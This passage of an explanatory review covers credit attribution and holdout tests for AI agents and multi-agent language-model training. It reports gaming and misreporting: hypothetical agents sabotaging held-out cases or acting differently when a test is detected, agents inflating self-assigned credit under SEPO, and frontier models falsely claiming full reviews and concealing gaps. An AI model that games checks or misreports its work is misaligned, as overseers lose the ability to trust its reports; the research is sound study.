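### Attribution reports compared with randomised tests

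More recent tests also find that attribution reports exaggerate, but by very different amounts. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, compared TikTok's attribution reports with 18 rounds of randomised tests of the ads it buys to attract new users. In the eight comparisons with published figures, the reports overstated the lift by 179% to 334%, which means that 64% to 77% of the credited users would have joined anyway. TikTok kept the overall figure confidential, so these eight may not be typical.

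Meta's reports came closer to the experimental results. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) studied 998 randomised ad experiments that measured 2,226 outcomes, such as purchases or page views. Last-click attribution with a seven-day window overstated the average lift per dollar by a third. It ranked campaigns fairly well (rank correlation 0.89) but predicted the size of each campaign's lift poorly (R-squared 0.19). Advertisers who used it to judge whether a campaign was worth the money would have contradicted the experimental result in 12% to 20% of cases.

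Gordon and colleagues suggest that last-click attribution works better on social media than on search engines. Someone who stops scrolling to click an ad may not have been planning to buy, whereas someone who searches for a product often was. One of the three researchers works at Meta, and the other two used to work there part-time.

Where experiments are too expensive, a model might learn the counterfactual from ordinary records instead. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tried this in *Close Enough?*, using 663 Facebook experiments and more than 5,000 facts about each user. The models still couldn't reliably reproduce the experimental results. Like FLARE's critics, the models had plenty of data on what happened but none on what the same people would have done otherwise.

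Training the model on the experiments themselves works better. Gordon and colleagues trained their PIE model on campaigns whose lift had been measured in experiments. It predicts the lift of untested campaigns from their features, including their last-click counts. Its predictions reached an R-squared of 0.88, or 0.72 for advertisers outside its training data. TikTok's system uses a similar idea and cut the error of its raw attribution figures by 91%.

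These models are riskier as a basis for payment. PIE assumes that the relationship between a campaign's features and its lift stays the same. If a publisher were paid for predicted lift, it could use fake clicks to raise the prediction without adding any customers. The owner would eventually discover this, but only by continuing to run experiments.

### What it costs to withhold an action

In the lamp example, withholding 1,000 presses leaves about 98 more corridors dark and saves 50 in pressing costs, so the owner loses a net 48 or so. If the switch were dead, withholding the presses would leave no more corridors dark, and the owner would still save the 50. The owner therefore loses from a holdout only if the agent is useful.

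Owners can limit the loss by withholding the action less often. The typical Meta experiment withheld ads from 10% of people. If the corridor's owner withheld 200 of the 2,000 presses instead of 1,000, the loss would fall to about 10, but the standard error would rise from 2.0 to 3.5 points. Meta can use small holdouts because its typical experiment included 7.4 million people.

Participants may also refuse to work without the tool being measured, and there is good reason not to rely on their own estimates of how much it contributed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomly allowed or banned AI tools on 246 programming tasks. Afterwards, the 16 developers estimated that the tools had cut their working time by 20%, but the tools had increased it by 19%.

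When METR (2026), the research organisation behind that trial, tried to repeat it with 57 developers and newer tools, the holdout became less reliable. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was banned. AI now appeared to save time, by 18% for developers from the first trial and 4% for new ones, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR thinks both are probably too low, because the missing tasks were the ones where developers expected AI to help most.

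These developers influenced the result by choosing which cases entered the trial, though they weren't gaming it. An agent paid for its measured lift could do the same deliberately. It could submit only quiet corridors to the test, have its pay rate set by the 27-point lift measured there, and then collect that rate in busy corridors as well.

### When the agent knows which cases are held out

A holdout works only if the agent doesn't interfere with the held-out cases. Suppose the owner flips a coin before each press to decide whether the agent may go ahead, and whenever the answer is no, the agent unplugs the sensor until the window closes. The lamp then comes on in 77.1% of the cases with a press and in none of the others, so the measured lift is 0.771, the same as the attribution bonus would have paid. By doing the same, even an agent with a dead switch would have a measured lift of 0.672.

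The owner can limit this by keeping the coin flip secret. The agent presses every time, but the owner has disconnected the switch in a randomly chosen half of the cases. If the lamp doesn't light at once, the agent can't tell whether the switch was disconnected or the press failed. It could unplug the sensor after every press that didn't work, but the sensor would then record darkness in both groups. The measured lift would be 0.30 with a working switch and 0 with a disconnected one. Secrecy therefore removes most of the gain from sabotage, but the owner has to protect the sensor to remove the rest.

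An agent may also recognise that a test is under way without knowing which cases are held out. If the test covers only certain corridors or weeks, the agent can press usefully there and go back to listening for footsteps everywhere else, as Honey allegedly changed its behaviour for auditors. The measured lift would then be accurate for the test but not for most of the work the owner pays for. To avoid this, the owner should draw held-out cases at random from all of the agent's work and not announce when the test begins.

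## What trained teams of language models show

Members of a team of language models have many opportunities for free riding and capture, because several models work on one answer, the team usually gets a single reward for it, and any member can add a message that changes nothing. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* catalogues 84 works on training such teams and on related subjects, and only one explicitly estimates the counterfactual effect of individual messages.

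A few recent studies have looked at whether training makes some team members idle and whether rewarding each member for its own contribution helps. None trained a team on an attribution bonus, so they provide only indirect evidence about capture.

### Lazy agents

In ReMA, two agents take turns on a problem. A meta-thinking agent plans and comments on progress, and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. Every turn earns the same reward, which depends only on the final answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* that after training, the reasoning agent often left its turn blank or only summarised or copied what the other agent had written.

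The researchers measured how much a turn mattered by hiding it from the model and recording how much the model's predictions for the next turn changed. Before training, both agents' turns mattered a good deal. After training, the reasoning agent's turns mattered much less than its partner's.

On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the team scored 75.0% before training and 74.4% after, a difference of three problems. Adding an instruction not to give trivial replies narrowed the imbalance and raised the score to 75.6%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one agent stopped contributing, but it provides little evidence that this lowered the team's score much.

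The lazy agent is a free rider, but it lacked the usual incentive because ReMA's reward did not penalize longer replies. Both roles also used the same model with different instructions, so the reasoning agent had no separate learner to exploit.

Zhang and colleagues blame the training formula, which divides the adjustment for each turn by the number of turns in the exchange. If two exchanges both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in six, each turn of the shorter one gets three times as much reinforcement, other things being equal. Lazy exchanges were shorter early in training, so their turns would have received more reinforcement.

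They add that the formula favours short exchanges after a failure too, by penalising them less. That looks like a mistake, because dividing a penalty by a smaller number makes it larger. The formula favours short successes and long failures, so it doesn't by itself mean that training prefers short exchanges overall. Removing the division reduced laziness but didn't eliminate it, which suggests that the division was part of the cause.

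Their full method also gives each turn credit for its influence. To measure this during training, they compare the probability of the next turn with and without the current turn in the context, and average the result over turns from other attempts that express a similar idea. Another reward teaches the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work and start again when that work has misled it. They report that the full method makes the agents less lazy.

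However, influence on the next turn is not the same as lift, because a confident but wrong suggestion can change everything the partner writes next and make the answer worse. The method keeps the reward for a correct final answer, and that reward has to offset any credit an agent earns for such suggestions.

### Paying the Thinker for what it adds

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, base the credit on the final answer instead. In their teams, a Thinker writes out some reasoning and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. Their method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer the same question without the Thinker's message. The Thinker's credit is a difference reward:

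$$\Delta = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{solo}}.$$

The credit is negative if the Thinker's message made the Solver's answer worse. The Thinker can't affect the baseline in that attempt, because the Solver writes its solo answer without seeing the message.

The Solver has no such baseline, because the team would produce no answer without it. Scoring the missing answer as 0 would give the Solver credit for the entire joint result, as a shared reward did. Li and colleagues instead reward the Solver for a mixture of the joint result and its solo result. The two count equally if the Thinker has made no difference on average, and the joint result counts for more as the Thinker becomes more helpful.

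They trained four models with CCPO and with a shared reward, using GRPO for both. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH500 and on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems.

| Model | MATH500, shared | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
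| Qwen3-4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

CCPO did slightly better on MATH500 with every model. On AMC23 it helped three models and hurt Qwen2.5-7B, which fell from 57.5% to 45.0%, or from 23 correct answers to 18. Including three more test sets, CCPO scored higher in 13 of 18 comparisons. With a different training algorithm, GSPO, it scored higher in seven comparisons, lower in five and the same in three.

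Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be luck. CCPO also used more computing, because the Solver had to answer every question extra times on its own. Li and colleagues did not control for this, and equal extra training might have improved results under the shared reward too.

### What CCPO's Thinkers contributed

Thinkers trained with CCPO helped their teams a little. When Li and colleagues removed the Thinker after training and tested the Solver alone, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 61.0% to 56.4% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 53.4% to 52.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 77.6% to 76.0% for Qwen2.5-7B.

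By these figures, an attribution bonus would have measured their work badly. If an owner had paid the Qwen2.5-7B Thinker 1 a bonus of 1 for every right answer that followed one of its messages, it would have earned 0.776 per question while adding only 0.016 right answers per question. About 98% of the bonus would have been for answers that the Solver could have supplied anyway, compared with 87% in the corridor.

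Li and colleagues didn't report the same test for teams trained on a shared reward, so there is no way to tell whether CCPO reduced free riding or whether its Thinkers contributed about as much as other Thinkers would have.

There is also reason to doubt that the difference reward caused the gains. GRPO makes several attempts at each question and reinforces those that did better than the group's average. If the Solver's solo answers to a question are all right or all wrong, subtracting them lowers every attempt's credit by the same amount, which cancels out when each attempt is compared with the average. The Thinker then learns exactly what it would have learned from the shared reward.

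If the solo answers vary, the subtraction adds noise. CCPO pairs each joint attempt with one solo attempt. If all four joint answers are right but only two of the four solo answers are, two Thinker messages get a credit of 0 and two get 1. Training then discourages the first two and encourages the other two, although all four messages led to a right answer and the pairing was arbitrary. With a shared reward, training would have neither encouraged nor discouraged any of the four.

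This follows from the formulas, but Li and colleagues don't report it. They prove that subtracting a good baseline can reduce noise, but their proof compares CCPO with a shared reward with no baseline subtracted, whereas GRPO already subtracts the group's average. The gains may have come from the Solver's changed reward, from the way CCPO weights different questions, or from chance.

### A price on helping a partner

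Agents in ReMA and CCPO lose no reward by helping, so these methods can't show whether an agent will stop helping when helping lowers its own reward. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, by Dane Malenfant, who co-developed the hidden-gift task, tests this with a text-based game. Each of two agents must choose from a list of options, one of which is unsafe. Only the agent's partner can find out which one, by making a query. The query reduces the partner's reward by 0.10, and the partner also gives up the chance to earn 0.35 on a task of its own. The partner can then post a warning for the agent to read.

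In one experiment, Malenfant scripted the partner's behaviour so that the team succeeded exactly when the agent queried. Success was worth 1 to the team, and he varied the agent's share of it. Querying benefits the agent only if its share exceeds $0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45$. An agent with a share of 0.40 loses 0.05 by querying, even though the team gains 0.55.

Malenfant repeated this at nine query costs. GPT-5.6 Sol followed its own incentive almost perfectly, never querying when its share was just below the predicted threshold and always querying when it was just above. The shares at which it switched differed from the predictions by 0.013 on average. Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra also switched close to the threshold, with average differences of 0.030 and 0.024.

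Two other models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5, kept querying more than half the time regardless of the payoffs. Fable queried in 97.9% of the cases where it lost by doing so. Opus did so in 46.3% of such cases, despite its small average error. Both models answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so they hadn't misunderstood them. In some of their written explanations, they acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping the partner from an unsafe choice.

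Some language models hold back help when helping brings them no reward, but others don't. This experiment tested released models that had read the payoffs in their instructions, so it doesn't show what they would learn if trained on those payoffs.

Malenfant also used a program called GEPA, in which a model reviews its own games and scores and proposes better instructions for itself, while its weights stay fixed. With the new instructions, Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but its use of queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In this version of the game, the option with the highest rating was always the unsafe one. All three sets of instructions told Muse to skip it and take the next best, which made queries unnecessary.

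With the optimised instructions, Muse's success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the link between ratings and safety, and to 0% when he made the lowest-rated option unsafe. With its original instructions, Muse succeeded in 89.1% and 100% of those games, respectively. The optimised instructions had made it worse at the job the game was supposed to test.

The shortcut was the better policy under the game's scoring, so taking it wasn't free riding. Two agents that did their own tasks and chose safely without a query could score 1.00, while two that queried could score at most 0.55. The result does show that a team's success rate is poor evidence of whether its members did the work the designer intended.

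Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT, rewards a query only for the difference it makes. It replays each game with the query and with the best alternative to it, in four versions that look identical but have different unsafe options. If the query helps in all four, the reward is the smallest gain; otherwise it is zero. A rule such as "skip the highest-rated option" can't work in all four. With instructions chosen using CREDIT, Muse and Opus queried every time and always succeeded, whichever option was unsafe.

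But the instructions are fixed once CREDIT chooses them, and Opus kept querying when it no longer helped. In the original game, all its queries beat the best alternative. That share fell to 25% when ratings were unrelated to safety and to zero when the lowest-rated option was unsafe. An attribution bonus for queries followed by success would have rewarded Opus in full in all three versions. So using counterfactual credit in training doesn't guarantee that an action will still make a difference when conditions change.

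Smaller models did worse. After CREDIT, OLMo-7B queried 99.0% of the time in the original game, but its teams succeeded only 42.2% of the time because agents often failed to pass on or use the information.

### A student project with an unreliable judge

A student project at Stanford tested counterfactual credit with a score that was often wrong. In *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, Park trained teams of three Llama-3.1-8B models to write code together. A smaller model, the monitor, read their conversation and code and gave a reward between 0 and 1. The monitor had no access to the tests that showed whether the code worked.

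Park compared three ways of using the monitor's score:

- **Shared reward.** Every agent receives the monitor's score for the team.
- **Per-agent grades.** The monitor also grades each agent's contribution, and the agent receives its own grade.
- **Counterfactual credit.** Park replaces one agent's contribution with a fresh sample and pays the agent the resulting difference in the monitor's score.

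Park trained each kind of team five times and tested it on 50 new problems. The over-reward gap is the monitor's average score minus the share of problems the team solved. The table also includes a single agent trained on the monitor's score.

| Training | Problems solved | Monitor's score | Over-reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Shared reward | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
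| Per-agent grades | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Counterfactual credit | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

The gap of 0.03 has a standard error of 0.05, so it might well be zero. Park concludes that an agent should earn credit for its marginal effect rather than a grade it can copy. The data support only part of this conclusion. Teams with individual grades had the same gap as teams with a shared reward, so the grades did no measurable extra harm.

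The gap measures how much excess reward the monitor gave to code that failed. It does not measure capture, which is how much of an agent's reward came from its partners' work. Park tested for free riding by replacing one trained agent with an untrained copy. In the three-agent teams, this changed the monitor's score by at most 0.03. Park takes this to mean that there was little free riding, but it could equally mean that any two agents could do the work without the third, which would make free riding easy.

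It isn't clear why counterfactual credit did so well. An agent that raises the monitor's score by sounding convincing still earns credit for the increase, so in theory its incentive is the same as under a shared reward. Teams with counterfactual credit ended with a lower monitor score than the other teams, even though they were trained to raise it. They may have learned less about how to raise the monitor's score. Park gives no results for an untrained team on the new problems, which would help settle this.

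Park describes a training rule that multiplies an agent's credit by how much better or worse the attempt was than the others. If an agent makes a below-average attempt even worse, both numbers are negative and their product is positive, so training would reinforce the harmful contribution. A replication should correct this before anyone relies on the 0.03 figure.

### Rewards based on an agent's own claims

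Asking the agents themselves who did the work is cheaper than replaying it. Li and colleagues tried this in a companion to CCPO called SEPO. The Thinker and the Solver each score their own contribution and their partner's. SEPO mixes an agent's score for itself with its partner's score for it, then converts the results into shares, $w_1$ and $w_2$, that add up to about 1. The reward for agent $i$ is

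$$r_i = \begin{cases} +1 + 0.2\,w_i & \text{if the team's answer is right,}\\ -1 - 0.2\,w_i & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

A larger share thus brings more credit after a success and more blame after a failure. That looks like a check on boasting, but it works only if the team fails often enough. The following calculation comes from the formula and is not a finding that Li and colleagues report. If the team succeeds with probability $P$ and an agent raises its share by $\delta$ without changing the answer, its expected reward changes by

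$$0.2\,\delta P - 0.2\,\delta(1-P) = 0.2\,\delta(2P-1).$$

This is positive whenever $P$ is above one half, so an agent gains by overstating its contribution whenever the team is more likely to succeed than to fail.

For example, suppose that each agent scores itself and its partner from 0 to 1, that the two scores an agent receives count equally, and that every score starts at 0.5. An agent that raises the score it gives itself to 1 increases its share from 0.5 to 0.6. If it also lowers the score it gives its partner to 0, its share becomes 0.75. If the team is right 80% of the time, the first change alone adds 0.012 to the agent's expected reward, and the two together add 0.03. If both agents make both changes, their shares return to 0.5 and the scores no longer show who helped.

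An agent that can recognise easy questions does even better by claiming as much credit as possible on those and as little as possible on hard ones. Its best claim depends on whether the answer is likely to be right, not on how much of the work it did. Eurisko's H59 also gained by adding itself to the record of a success, but this agent has to guess the outcome first.

SEPO has an optional correction that subtracts the agent's average share across all its attempts at the same question. This removes any gain from overstating equally every time. But an attempt with a larger claim than the others still receives more reward after a success, so training continues to favour larger claims.

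A bonus of at most 0.2 can matter even next to a reward of +1 or −1. When all of a team's attempts at a question are right, only the bonus differs between them. Standard GRPO takes the difference between each attempt's reward and the group average, then divides it by the spread of the group's rewards, which magnifies small differences. If one of four right answers earns 0.02 more than the other three, training reinforces it as strongly as it would reinforce the only right answer out of four.

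Li and colleagues tested SEPO with GSPO, the other algorithm, which scales rewards in a similar way. SEPO scored higher than the shared reward in six of 15 comparisons, lower in three and the same in six. The researchers don't report whether the agents' claims grew during training, which accuracy alone can't show. They offer no theoretical guarantee for SEPO and warn that self and peer scores can be "noisy or exploitable".

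### Claims that models already make

Even without a reward like SEPO's, models' reports about their own work can be unreliable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on long review tasks, such as checking a set of mathematical proofs or looking for security faults in code. It compared each model's final report with the record of what the model had opened. A file counted as reviewed if the model had seen at least one line that appeared in no other file.

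Even by this generous standard, the models left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the model claimed a full review, in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and in only about a fifth did it admit the gap. Models that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the faults that the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% when models had opened every file.

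In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to hand part of the work to subagents, helpers that a model starts for itself. The models then covered more files. But where gaps remained, between 83% and 100% of each model's reports concealed them.

An owner who rewarded models according to such reports would often reward work that hadn't happened. This differs from capture, in which another controller did the work. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as read whether the main model or a subagent had read it, so their figures don't measure how often a model takes credit for a subagent's work. They also chose long, demanding tasks because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so the rates can't be assumed to hold in ordinary use.

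These false reports also do not show that a reward for attribution caused them. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for appearing to have finished, but they say that testing this was beyond the scope of their work. They cite OpenAI's explanation that o3, an earlier model, made similar claims because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. If that is right, the cause was a reward for convincing results, which a model can earn while working alone.

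*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how a model divides credit with a partner. The researchers paired 800 agents, which all ran on Llama-3.3-70B but had different instructions about taking risks. Each agent chose how far to venture towards food guarded by a predator. The pair then went to the midpoint of their choices and shared any gain or loss. Afterwards, each agent rated its own share of the credit or blame on a five-point scale from 0 to 1.

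On average, the share of credit the agents claimed for gains was 3.1 percentage points higher than the share of blame they accepted for losses. The difference was 8.1 points among people who had done the same task. The agents' bias came mostly from the partner who took more risk, who claimed 65.6% of the credit and accepted 56.8% of the blame. Among people, it came mostly from the more cautious partner, who claimed 46.9% of the credit and accepted 30.0% of the blame.

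The agents gave the midpoint, an equal split, on 74% of trials. Such answers would make a rule like SEPO harmless but nearly useless, because equal shares don't distinguish between the agents. No reward depended on the ratings in Okada and colleagues' experiment, but a model trained under SEPO's formula would gain by claiming more than half whenever it expected the team to succeed.
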